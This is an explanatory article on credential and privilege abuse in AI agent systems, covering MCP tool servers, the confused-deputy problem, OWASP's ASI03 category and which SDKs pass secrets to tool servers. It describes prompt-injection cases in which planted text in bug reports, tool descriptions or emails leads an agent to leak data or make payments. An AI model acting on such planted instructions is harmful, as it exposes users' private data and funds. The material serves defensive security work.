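# Identity and privilege abuse in AI agent systems: limiting what one compromised tool can reach

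## How agents, tools and inherited authority fit together

Identity and privilege abuse is the misuse of the passwords, keys and permissions that an AI agent works with. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, such as ones that search a mailbox, query a database or post a message. The model only produces text. A conventional program, the orchestrator, runs the agent, starts or contacts its tools and passes messages between them. Because the orchestrator has to reach every tool, it often holds the secrets for all of them. A secret is any password, key or token that gives access to whoever presents it. If each tool inherits all the orchestrator's secrets, an attacker who takes over the least important tool gets them all. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, lists this problem as ASI03, though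 the underlying problem is about fifty years old.

An agent usually gets its tools from a tool server, which is a separate program or remote service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a very widely used open standard for the messages between orchestrators and tool servers. When the MCP project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's description of the architecture calls the orchestrator the "host". The host opens a separate connection to each tool server, keeps the full conversation to itself and decides what each server receives.

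### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the open bugs in a company's payments software and post a summary in the team's chat. The orchestrator can use two tool servers, one for the bug tracker and one for the chat service.

1. **User to orchestrator.** On a hosted product the user signs in, and the browser then presents a session token with each message. On the user's own laptop there may be no sign-in at all, since whoever is logged in to the laptop counts as the user.
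2. **Orchestrator to model.** The orchestrator sends the request, along with descriptions of the available tools, to the company that hosts the model, and presents an API key that identifies the paying account. The model replies with a proposed call: the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case a search for open bugs in the payments project. MCP does not govern this hop.
3. **Orchestrator to tool server.** The orchestrator turns the proposal into an MCP message. If the tool server is remote, the orchestrator normally attaches an access token. If the server runs on the same machine, it typically attaches nothing.
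4. **Tool server to outside service.** The tool server calls the bug tracker and presents a secret that the tracker accepts. This is the secret that opens the company's actual data.

The results return along the same path, and the orchestrator adds the text of the bug reports to the model's input. Strangers may have written some of those reports. The model then proposes a second call, to the chat tool, which needs another secret. This small task has used four or five secrets, none of which had to be in the model's input.

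### Two ways to run a tool server

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard arrangements. In the "stdio" (standard input and output) arrangement, the orchestrator launches the tool server as a child process on its own machine. The server reads requests from its standard input, one per line, and writes replies to its standard output. There is no network address or login. By default, the server runs under the same user account as the orchestrator, so it can open the same files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers to warn users about this access and to start local servers in a sandbox with few privileges.

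The child still needs a secret for hop 4. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says only that servers on stdio should "retrieve credentials from the environment". It does not define "environment", but developers usually take it to mean the process environment, a list of plain-text names and values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. One entry might hold the user's preferred language and the next the token for the bug tracker. Any code inside the process can read every entry, including code from a library the developer has never looked at. A program that starts another ordinarily passes on a copy of its own list unless it supplies a different one, though how much an MCP orchestrator passes on by default depends on its SDK. If the orchestrator's environment contains the tracker token, the chat token and the model's API key, and it passes on the whole list, the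 bug-tracker server receives a chat token it doesn't need.

With Streamable HTTP, the alternative, the tool server is a web service that receives each message as an HTTP request. It runs as its own process, usually on someone else's machine, and inherits nothing from the orchestrator. If the server uses MCP's authorisation scheme, every request must carry an access token that is valid for only one service, called its audience. The server must not accept or forward tokens issued for any other service. This is much tidier than a shared environment, but authorisation is optional in MCP, so a remote server that does not check who is calling can still conform to the standard. Remote servers also concentrate risk. The Model Context Protocol project notes that local servers typically serve one client and remote servers many, so a remote server with a thousand users may hold tokens for all of them.

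One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. The orchestrator can enforce this for messages but not for files, because two child processes running under the same account can read each other's configuration.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations and that a system can hold accountable. HTTP has separate error codes for authentication and authorisation failures. An MCP server returns 401 when the token is missing, expired or meant for another service, and 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the operation, as when a client with permission to read files tries to write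 one.

A name alone does not authenticate the program that gives it. The July release announcement includes a sample tool call in which a program asks a tool called "search" for "otters" and gives its own name as "my-app", but any other program could give the same name.

On most computers the principal is the user account. If one person starts ten tool servers, they all count as one principal for file permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace this to the access control list, the usual record of who may use a resource. The list has to name its subjects, and it is hard to keep current when they constantly come and go, as running programs do. Administrators therefore list people and accounts, which are stable, instead of programs.

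### Ambient authority and the overwritten billing file

When a program opens a file, it calls open() with the file's name, and the operating system allows or refuses the call based on the account the program runs under. The program presents no credential and cannot indicate which of its permissions it means to use. Miller and his co-authors call this ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens when the right person walks up.

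More loosely, ambient authority is permission a program can use just by naming a resource, because of the account it runs under or the environment it runs in. A token in the environment is strictly a key, since some code has to present it. But many programming libraries automatically look for a key there and attach it to requests, so a developer who writes "fetch the open bugs" never chooses a credential.

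None of this does much harm while a program works for one party, but *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the harm that can follow when it works for two. The account, "a nearly true story", is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on which language features people used, the staff had the compiler write to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging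 output replaced the billing records.

Checking the compiler's identity could not have prevented this. The operating system identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler did have permission to write in SYSX. But the request did not indicate whose purpose the write served. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and its licence, with no way to keep the two apart. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority.

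Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and all of them fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write to SYSX, because some people have legitimate access there and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A ban on BILL alone leaves the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise it whenever a new one appeared. Hardy leaves access lists as an exercise for the reader, with a hint that STAT needs protection too. Even if a stricter list let the compiler write only to STAT in that directory, a customer could name STAT as the output file and wipe out the statistics.

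Tymshare tried to fix this with a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or specify which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some needed authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The debugging code in the story was correct when it was written, and it became wrong when somebody granted the compiler a licence for an unrelated reason. A tool server's code can become wrong in the same way as soon as an administrator adds a permission to the account it runs under.

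Deputies of this sort still occur in systems with no language model. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes one in tool servers that act as a proxy for another company's service. The proxy presents the same client ID to that company whoever is using it. When a user approves the proxy, the company records the consent in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link. Because the browser still has the cookie, the company skips its consent screen and the authorisation code goes to an address the attacker chose, although the user had consented only to a different client. The guide requires the proxy to obtain consent for each client separately.

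### Capabilities and least privilege

Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies one resource and carries the right to use it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT, and a customer who runs it supplies a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, with no need for file names or permission checks. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it to hand over, even if they know the file's name.

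A Unix file descriptor, a reference to an open file, is close to this. A program can open a file under its user's permissions and pass the descriptor to another program, which can then use the file without needing its own permission to open it.

Least privilege is the more familiar rule. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes their reasoning that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and makes improper uses less likely by reducing interactions among privileged programs. Least privilege would have protected BILL, which the compiler never needed to write, but not STAT. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler writes the billing file as part of its normal work,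 so it has no excess privilege to remove, and the customer's trick still succeeds.

They argue that capabilities help with both problems. Each running copy of a program can have its own small set of permissions, which makes least privilege practical at a much finer level than the user account. If a program can name a resource only by presenting the right to it, a customer cannot point the compiler at a file the customer has no right to use.

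Critics mainly doubted that capabilities could be contained or taken back. Wallach and three co-authors objected in 1997 that any code with a capability "must be trusted to care for it properly", since two programs that can exchange references can share their rights. Defenders reply that a program can pass a capability only along a connection it already has, so a designer can confine the program by withholding connections. To make a capability revocable, they suggest handing out a forwarder, which relays requests to the real resource, and keeping the switch that turns it off.

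Both replies seem right for the systems Miller and colleagues had in mind, where the operating system or the language runtime keeps capabilities separate from data. Most agent systems do not enforce that separation. Their tokens are strings of characters, so a tool server that can send text can send a token. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's 1984 argument against confinement is valid wherever a system cannot distinguish the transfer of a capability from the transfer of data. A token that works for only one service and one operation has much in common with a capability, but those limits do not prevent it from being passed on.

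The rest depends on implementing capabilities correctly and granting them carefully. Miller and colleagues accept that removing ambient authority does not guarantee an unconfused deputy. A program that holds separate keys but tries each one until one works has the same problem as the compiler. So would an orchestrator that holds ten narrow tokens and uses whichever one works. Hardy adds that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Anyone retrofitting an agent with capabilities may face the same problem.

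### Hostile tools and deceived agents

Tymshare's compiler was benign software that a customer misdirected. Agent systems can be misdirected in the same way, and they may also include malicious tools.

A hostile tool is one whose code an attacker controls. The attacker may have published the tool server for that purpose, or may have altered it after people came to trust it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) discusses the second case as a "rug pull". As soon as the code starts, it can read its environment, open any file its account can open, and send the contents to any address the network allows, all without the agent's cooperation. An approval prompt in the orchestrator does not help, because the theft involves no tool call to approve. The risk depends on the tool's reach, meaning all the secrets and actions an attacker gains by controlling that one component.

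When an agent is deceived, the tool server works as its developer intended, but the agent makes a harmful call. Suppose a stranger filed one of the bug reports in the earlier example and included a line telling the reader to copy the company's private bug reports into a public chat channel. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats the line as an instruction and proposes the calls. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to the fact that a language model predicts the next token from all the text it has received, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that programmers can repair an ordinary deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of deception with a language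 model. As with BILL, every identity check passes, because the chat token is valid, the tool server is the right one and posting messages is its job.

Hostile tools and deceived agents need different defences. Running each tool in its own process with its own secrets limits what a hostile tool can steal, but does little when an agent misuses a permission that the tool legitimately has. Checking each call against what the user wanted can stop a deceived agent, but the check never runs when hostile code reads a file directly.

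An attacker can also combine the two. Tool servers describe their tools in text that becomes part of the model's input. Gaire and colleagues report demonstrations in which hidden instructions in a description led an agent to read and leak files. A hostile server that holds no secrets can therefore still try to make the agent use another, legitimate tool on the server's behalf.

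## What the OWASP category covers

OWASP is best known for its "Top 10" lists, each covering the risks its contributors consider most serious in one kind of software. Its GenAI Security Project began with a list for applications built on language models, and in December 2025 it added one for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the group within the project that wrote them.

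### How OWASP made the list

OWASP's release announcement (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies, and describes over a year of research and review. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, reports thousands of comments on an early public draft. The project's review board included members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team and Oracle. Slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, list Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among the organisations consulted.

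Some of the drafting is still visible on GitHub. kenhuangus (2025) posted a version of the ASI03 entry on 16 September, and Carl then reworked it in *Update ASI03_Identity_and_Privilege_Abuse .md*. Carl's draft had a heading for "Credential and Token Mismanagement", which covered API keys written into code, secrets left in logs and agents tricked into revealing their own credentials. The final list of patterns has no such heading, unfortunately for anyone worried about tool servers, because a token in a shared environment is a clear case of mismanagement and fits the listed patterns less well.

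OWASP's page for the list still showed the December 2025 edition in August 2026. In spring 2026, a contributor called agent-morrow proposed text for a blank ASI03 template in one of the project's repositories. In the proposal, *Fill ASI03*, which is not an official revision, agent-morrow asserts that no current agent protocol caps the permissions one agent hands to another, so the recipient gets everything by default. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP published a governance report in 2026 asking organisations to set clear ownership, permissions and lifecycle controls for agent identities.

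### Definition and the attribution gap

ASI03 covers attacks that gain unauthorized access by exploiting how agents trust one another and delegate authority. An attacker might manipulate a delegation chain, an inherited role, a task's control flow or the agent's context, which includes cached credentials and conversation history. This summary follows *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* by Velida, a developer who worked through the entry while securing Biotrackr, a health-tracking side project. Sotiropoulos describes the problem more briefly as an agent that "inherits more authority than it should have".

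In this entry, an agent's identity includes both its persona, meaning the defined role by which others know it, and any key, token or certificate that represents it. The persona is easier to fake, because anyone can copy a description without having to steal a credential.

Most companies' identity systems have accounts for people and conventional programs, and an agent typically borrows one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* traces the category to this mismatch. According to the entry, an agent without its own identity works in an "attribution gap", where least privilege becomes impossible.

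Suppose two agents share one service account on a company's bug tracker. One writes summaries and only needs to read tickets, while the other manages releases and needs to close them. If a ticket disappears, the tracker's log shows only the account's name, not which agent was responsible. The tracker also can't grant permissions to each agent separately, so both can close tickets even though only one needs to. An administrator can remove permissions that neither agent uses, but the account must keep every permission that any agent sharing it needs, and that set grows with each new agent.

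### Five patterns of abuse

The entry describes five common patterns. In unscoped privilege inheritance, a powerful agent gives a task to a narrower one and passes along all its access. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a high-privilege token for the company's GitHub repositories. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. As written, the pattern concerns agents that inherit access from other agents, but the same problem occurs when an orchestrator passes its whole environment to a tool server. The security firm Zealynx classifies this as ASI03 and recommends giving each MCP server a dedicated user account and only the environment variables it needs.

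Agents can also keep privileges in memory. Suppose an administrator has an agent log in to a server to install a patch, and the agent caches the login. If a colleague without administrator rights later continues the same session and asks the agent to create a new account on that server, it can still use the cached login to do so. Carl's draft proposed fetching the credential from a vault for each action, so that it never enters the agent's memory. Biotrackr has a milder version of this problem because all its sessions share one cache of tool responses. Velida points out that the app could serve one user's cached data to another if it ever had more than one user.

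The third pattern is misplaced trust between agents, in which a low-privilege agent relays a plausible instruction to a more powerful one. A mail-sorting agent might read a stranger's message asking for payment of an invoice and forward the request to a finance agent. If the finance agent pays because the request came from another agent in the system, it has become a confused deputy, and the payment goes through without the mail agent needing a payment token.

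In the pattern programmers call "time of check to time of use", a permission changes after the system checks it but before the system acts on it. A manager approves a purchase at nine, the finance department cuts the manager's spending limit at noon, and the agent places the order at three based on the morning's approval. Conventional software has the same flaw, but the gap between check and use is often milliseconds. An agent's task can run for hours, which leaves much more time for circumstances to change.

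Finally, an attacker can forge an agent's identity. Suppose a company keeps an internal directory of agents, and the attacker adds one described as the payroll assistant. Other agents find the description and send the new agent salary data without asking for a credential, so the attacker doesn't need to steal one.

### Recommended measures

Velida quotes the entry's measures in full. In condensed form, they are:

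- Give each agent its own identity, and issue short-lived tokens that cover one task.
- Run each session in a sandbox with separate permissions and memory, and wipe its state between tasks.
- Check each privileged step again with a central policy engine that consults outside data.
- Require a person's approval for high-privilege or irreversible actions.
- Tie each token to a signed statement of its subject, audience, purpose and session, and reject it if the request doesn't match.
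- Limit permissions by subject, resource, purpose and duration. Require a new login when the context changes, and revoke access when an agent is idle or behaves oddly.
- Watch for agents that gain permissions indirectly through delegation, request new ones or reuse tokens for another purpose.
- Evaluate identity platforms that manage agents as non-human identities, such as Microsoft Entra.

Nearly all of these concern the agent and its tokens. The sandboxing measure would stop the cached-login attack, because wiping the agent's state between tasks removes the login before the colleague's request arrives. But two tool servers that share an environment could still read each other's secrets while working on the same task.

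### Classifying a finding

The list's entries describe different parts of an attack, so a single incident often matches several. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs. Excess privilege is also central to ASI03. ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers compromised components such as tools and plugins, and ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay.

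A practical way to choose is to ask which repair would have prevented the harm:

1. If the component held authority it did not need for the task, and removing that authority would have stopped the attack, the finding belongs under ASI03.
2. If the authority was appropriate and the agent used it badly, ASI02 fits better.
3. If someone supplied or altered a component, and checking that component would have stopped the attack, use ASI04.
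4. If protecting or authenticating the messages between agents would have stopped it, use ASI07.

Where two repairs were missing, it makes sense to record both categories. Three cases show how this works near the borders.

**Deleted records (ASI02 or ASI03).** Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then sends the affected data outside the company with its permitted email tool. This is ASI02 because deleting old records was the tool's job and the agent had permission for each action, so a token with fewer permissions would have stopped the tool from working.

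If the tool was only meant to list old items but could delete them because it had inherited an administrator's token, the attack would look the same from outside. It would be classified as ASI03, however, because a read-only token would have prevented the deletion no matter how badly the model behaved. The login-software company Auth0 makes a similar distinction. Limiting an agent to a calendar tool controls which tools it can call, but if that tool logs in with the user's full Google token, it still has full access to the account.

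**A malicious update (ASI04 or ASI03).** An attacker slips hostile code into an update of the bug-tracker tool server. The code reads the environment and copies the tokens for both the tracker and the chat service. The main category is ASI04, because the attack began with a compromised component, which would have had the tracker token in any case. The loss of the chat token should also be recorded under ASI03, because the server had no use for that token.

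If an auditor notices the shared environment before anyone attacks, the finding is ASI03 alone, because no component has been compromised. A team that waits for a supply chain incident before recording anything will miss the flaw that determines how bad the incident is.

**A fake peer (ASI07 or ASI03).** In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied descriptor. Other agents accept it and send it coordination messages, which the attacker intercepts or modifies. The slides classify this as ASI07, which seems right because the attacker gains control over messages. ASI03 would fit better if the fake agent issued commands and the others obeyed because its descriptor made it look like an administrator. The attacker would then have gained privileges through a false identity.

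This distinction is hard to draw, and competent reviewers could classify the same report differently. Making each agent prove its identity cryptographically would block both versions.

### The link to Excessive Agency

ASI03 derives from "Excessive Agency", which ranked sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language models and covers models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task requires. PointGuard AI calls ASI03 the "agentic evolution" of that entry, but Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* argues that the agentic list splits Excessive Agency across four entries, including goal hijacking and tool misuse.

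Excessive Agency rose to third in the August 2026 edition. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that OWASP had also changed its method, with a community vote counting for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. The data come from 7,714 incidents involving language models, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Zenity sells protection for agents, and Bargury sat on the agentic list's review board, but the security company Invicti gives the same account.

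A risk's rank can differ greatly from its frequency in the incident records. Prompt injection stayed first, although according to CyberSaint the incident records alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. This is possible because the vote carries more weight than the incident data. Suppose each risk had a vote score and an incident score, both from 0 to 1. A risk with the top vote and no incidents would have a combined score of 0.75. To beat it, a risk with the highest possible incident score would still need more than two thirds of the maximum vote.

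OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that years of prevention work have suppressed successful attacks. That is plausible, but a count of recorded incidents can't distinguish it from two other explanations. Voters may have overrated the danger, or the records may tend to describe the damage and leave out the planted text that caused it, which would put some prompt injections under other headings.

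None of this shows how common identity and privilege abuse is. Excessive Agency is broader than ASI03, and the agentic list appeared before OWASP adopted the new method. The "03" doesn't mean that the problem is the third most frequent. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a specific incident for six of the ten entries. For goal hijacking, for example, they name the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. For ASI03, they mention leaked credentials in general but name no specific incident.

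### What the category can and cannot settle

ASI03 describes a risk and recommends measures, but it doesn't define what a system must do to pass. In Biotrackr, for example, the agent has its own identity, which many agents lack, and its tools can only read. Every tool call goes through a gateway that checks a key or token. Velida presents this as the measure on authorising each action, but acknowledges that the gateway doesn't check whether the call is consistent with the user's question. The agent's database token specifies a subject and an audience but no purpose or session. Its database role never expires and permits any operation open to a data contributor, not only reads. An auditor could use the entry to justify either approving this as a sensible design for a small project or rejecting it.

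Because the entries overlap, a claim to have "addressed ASI03" is even vaguer. Descope, which sells identity software and so has an interest in the conclusion, found at least one identity-related measure under each of the ten risks. A company that introduces short-lived tokens could therefore claim progress on several entries without checking what a particular tool can reach.

The OWASP list is probably meant as a common starting point, which is a fair reply to the complaint that its categories overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it a "north star" and a "shared language", and OWASP (2025) officially describes it as "a clear starting point for reducing agentic AI risks". Two teams can file the same inherited token under different category numbers and still agree on what to fix. This does not justify using the list as a certificate.

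In September 2026, OWASP announced the donation of an Agent Control Standard, which it says extends its guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement". Teams that want a pass/fail criterion for ASI03 still have to write their own, such as "No tool server can read a secret that belongs to another server", which can be tested.

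## Tracing what one compromised tool can reach

To test whether one tool server can read another's secrets, a team first has to know where the secrets are and which programs can reach them. Both depend on how the orchestrator starts each tool, which user account the tool runs under, what else is on the disk and where the machine is, so no single configuration file shows them.

### An agent with ten tools

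Consider a company whose agent works through ten tool servers. Together they need twelve secrets, and only one tool needs each secret.

| Tool server | Secrets it needs |
|---|---|
| Web search | Search API key |
| Bug tracker | Tracker token |
| Chat | Chat token |
| Email | Mailbox token |
| Calendar | Calendar token |
| Documents | Document-store token |
| Code | Repository token, package-registry token |
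| Customer database | Database password |
| File storage | Storage key |
| Payments | Payment API key, refund-signing key |

The orchestrator also has a few secrets of its own, such as the model's API key. No tool needs them, so they are not among the twelve.

In the company's first and simplest arrangement, all ten tool servers run on one cloud machine, as child processes of the orchestrator and under the same user account. The twelve secrets are in a plain-text configuration file, and a launch script copies them into the orchestrator's environment. Ten tools and twelve secrets make 120 tool-secret pairs. The company's work requires the tool to read the secret in 12 of these pairs, but in the worst case it can do so in the other 108 as well.

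Suppose an attacker takes over the web search server through a malicious update. The search key is worth little, since a thief could only use it to run searches at the company's expense. The damage depends on how many of the other eleven secrets the malicious code can reach, and it has several routes to them.

### Variables copied at start-up

If the orchestrator passes on its environment variables unchanged, the search server starts with all twelve secrets in memory. Reading them requires no file access or network connection, and programs read their own variables all the time, so a monitoring system would have little to detect.

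The tool server keeps its copy of the token until it exits. If an administrator deletes the token from the orchestrator's configuration at noon, a server that started at nine still has it.

Programs ordinarily pass on all their environment variables to the programs they launch, but two of the official kits for building MCP software pass only some of them to tool servers. In the Python kit, documented in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the code that launches a server copies only a short list of variables that the project considers "safe to inherit", then adds whatever the developer has set for that server. On Unix-like systems the list has six entries, including the user's home directory and the search path for programs. The kit also drops any value that begins with "()", the form in which some shells export functions, because the project considers these a security risk.

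The TypeScript kit has the same kind of allowlist. In version 2, the allowlist applies when the developer does not specify an environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*. Glama's *Codebase MCP*, a third-party copy of the code, includes the same check for functions. With either kit, the search server would receive a few harmless values and its own search key.

This closes the most direct route, but the search server may still be able to read the orchestrator's full list, even though the kit did not pass it on. Linux ordinarily lets a process read the environment that another process under the same account started with.

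### What other kits and products pass on

Unlike the Python kit, version 1 of the C# kit by default gives the tool server every variable the orchestrator has, according to Model Context Protocol's *Transports*. The documentation warns that keys for Amazon's cloud, GitHub and OpenAI "automatically flow into the child process". Developers can turn inheritance off, but the project warns that some servers will not start without variables such as proxy settings or the location of a programming library.

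Version 2 of the SDK came out in July 2026. Microsoft's *Announcing v2.0 of the official MCP C# SDK* (2026) lists changed defaults for sessions and protocol versions but does not mention environment variables. Microsoft also promises that stable version 1 code will keep working. Version 2 has therefore probably kept full inheritance of environment variables.

Go leaves the choice of environment to the developer. In a prototype of the official kit in Go's code repository, the developer supplies a ready-made command, which the kit starts unchanged. If the command does not specify an environment, Go's standard library gives the new process the current one, so a developer who overlooks this passes on every variable in it.

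The Rust kit also lets a server inherit its parent's environment variables. The source code in docs.rs' *rmcp 1.7.0* connects the server's input and output without changing its environment, and a new Rust process inherits its parent's variables by default. The kit's support for the July 2026 protocol was still in beta when Model Context Protocol announced the revision, so later versions may differ. Java's standard process launcher also starts with a copy of the parent's environment, but it is unclear whether the Java kit clears that copy before launching the server.

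A finished product can pass on more or fewer environment variables than its development kit does by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users list variables in the "env" block of a settings file. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code writes these variables into its own process environment, and its subprocesses inherit them, including any set to an empty string. A local tool server is a subprocess, so it probably inherits them too.

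Where a user puts a secret therefore affects who and what can read it. Anthropic's "--env" option attaches a variable to one tool server, so a tracker token set this way is meant only for the bug tracker. If the token is in a settings file instead, it enters Claude Code's own environment, and other subprocesses can inherit it. If that file is the project's shared settings file, the token also goes into source control, where everyone with access to the repository can read it.

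OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, appears to be stricter. A change to its code, *feat: update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*, defines a small set of variables that every new tool server receives. A code comment cites MCP guidance that servers inherit only a subset, such as the user name, home directory and search path. The change is undated, so the current release may behave differently. LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building agents, also passes on a subset by default. The subset depends on the operating system.

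Crush, an open-source coding agent written in Go, instead expanded the set of variables it passes to tool servers. It used to start each server with only the variables in that server's configuration. *fix(mcp): append to os.Environ() (#1242)* (Becker), a small edit, added Crush's entire environment. The change was probably meant to fix the compatibility problem described in the C# warning, since a server that doesn't receive the search path may fail to find the programs it needs. A shorter list that included the search path would have solved that problem without giving the server every token.

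| Kit or product | What a local tool server receives by default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Python kit | Short allowlist, plus variables set for that server | Official documentation |
| TypeScript kit, version 2 | Short allowlist, if the developer specifies nothing | Official documentation (beta) |
| C# kit, version 1 | Whole environment | Official documentation, with a warning |
| C# kit, version 2 | Probably the whole environment | Inference from the release announcement |
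| Go kit | Whole environment, if the developer specifies nothing | Prototype code and standard library |
| Rust kit 1.7.0 | Whole environment, if the developer specifies nothing | Source code |
| Java kit | Unclear | Java's own default is to copy everything |
| Claude Code | Probably inherits Claude Code's variables | Official documentation on subprocesses |
| Codex | Restricted set | Undated code change |
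| LangChain | Subset that varies by operating system | Official documentation |
| Crush | Whole environment, plus variables set for that server | Undated code change |

These defaults change between versions, and a developer can override most of them with one line. An auditor can check them by starting a harmless program in place of the tool server and having it list the names, but not the values, of the variables it receives.

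### Files under the same user account

The search server runs under the orchestrator's account, so it can open the configuration file and read all twelve secrets. The allowlist doesn't prevent this, and one of the few variables it passes on contains the location of the home directory, where such files usually are.

The configuration file is the most obvious target, but the same account can often also read keys for logging in to other servers, saved logins for cloud services, browser data and old logs. On a developer's laptop, these may be worth more to an attacker than the agent's own twelve secrets, and people are unlikely to list them as part of the agent.

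*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, reports that official tool servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took long-lived keys from command-line arguments or environment variables. Host applications often kept these keys in plain-text files. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let every user of the computer read it.

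Cursor and Windsurf, two coding applications, stored conversation logs with the same permissions. This exposed keys that some users had typed into the chat for the model to pass to a tool. A wrapper called Superargs explicitly supported this practice.

A community-built tool server for Figma, the design application, had both problems. Users could set their Figma token through a tool call, which left the token in the conversation. The server then saved the token to a file that anyone on the computer could read and, under some system settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the user's token with one from the attacker's own Figma account. The user would then unknowingly save confidential designs to that account.

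Trail of Bits focused mostly on the world-readable permissions, which matter on shared computers, although another user's access to a file also depends on the permissions of the folders above it. World-readable permissions hardly matter for the search server in the example, because it runs as the file's owner and could still read the file if access were restricted to the owner. The firm recommended tightening permissions only as a last resort. It preferred short-lived tokens obtained through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access by signing in through a browser. For services that did not support OAuth, it recommended the operating system's encrypted credential storage over any plain-text file.

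Anthropic now recommends HTTP for connecting Claude Code to remote tool servers, and that connection supports OAuth, so users need fewer long-lived keys. A configuration file can now also refer to a variable by name instead of containing the token. This keeps the token out of backups and source control, but the token must be in Claude Code's environment when the reference is resolved. If tool servers inherit that environment, a compromised server can read the token there.

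Under the July 2026 version of MCP, local servers are still supposed to get their credentials from the environment, so something has to put the credentials there. The 2025 findings don't show what permissions current versions of Claude Desktop, Cursor or Windsurf set. A directory listing on one of the company's machines would show them in a few seconds.

### Plug-ins that share one process

Some orchestrators load a tool as a plug-in inside their own process, which is faster and simpler than starting another program. In the C# kit, for example, a developer can connect an orchestrator and a tool server through memory within one program. Model Context Protocol suggests this for testing, embedding a server in a larger application and avoiding network overhead. Claude Code also supports in-process servers, but only an application built around it can register one.

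The two sides still exchange ordinary MCP messages, so a diagram of the system looks the same as before, but no operating-system boundary separates them. A process has one address space, and native code anywhere in it can generally read whatever the rest of the program has in memory. That includes the model's API key, any token the orchestrator has just received for a remote service, and all twelve secrets if the orchestrator has loaded them. It also includes the full conversation, which MCP is designed to keep from individual servers.

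Encrypting the configuration file does not protect secrets from a hostile plug-in, because the orchestrator has to decrypt them before using them. Fetching each secret at the last moment only shortens the time in which the plug-in can find it. Some language runtimes restrict what a plug-in can touch, but a company should assume a plug-in can reach everything the orchestrator can unless it has a specific reason to think otherwise.

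Separate processes are an improvement, but they don't fully isolate tools that share an account. Depending on the system's settings, one process may be able to inspect another's memory as a debugger does.

### The machine's cloud identity

Cloud providers let an administrator attach an identity to a virtual machine, with permissions such as reading a storage bucket. A program on the machine requests credentials for that identity from the metadata service, at a local network address, without needing a password. Developers therefore don't have to store a cloud key on the machine, and this works well when the machine runs a single program.

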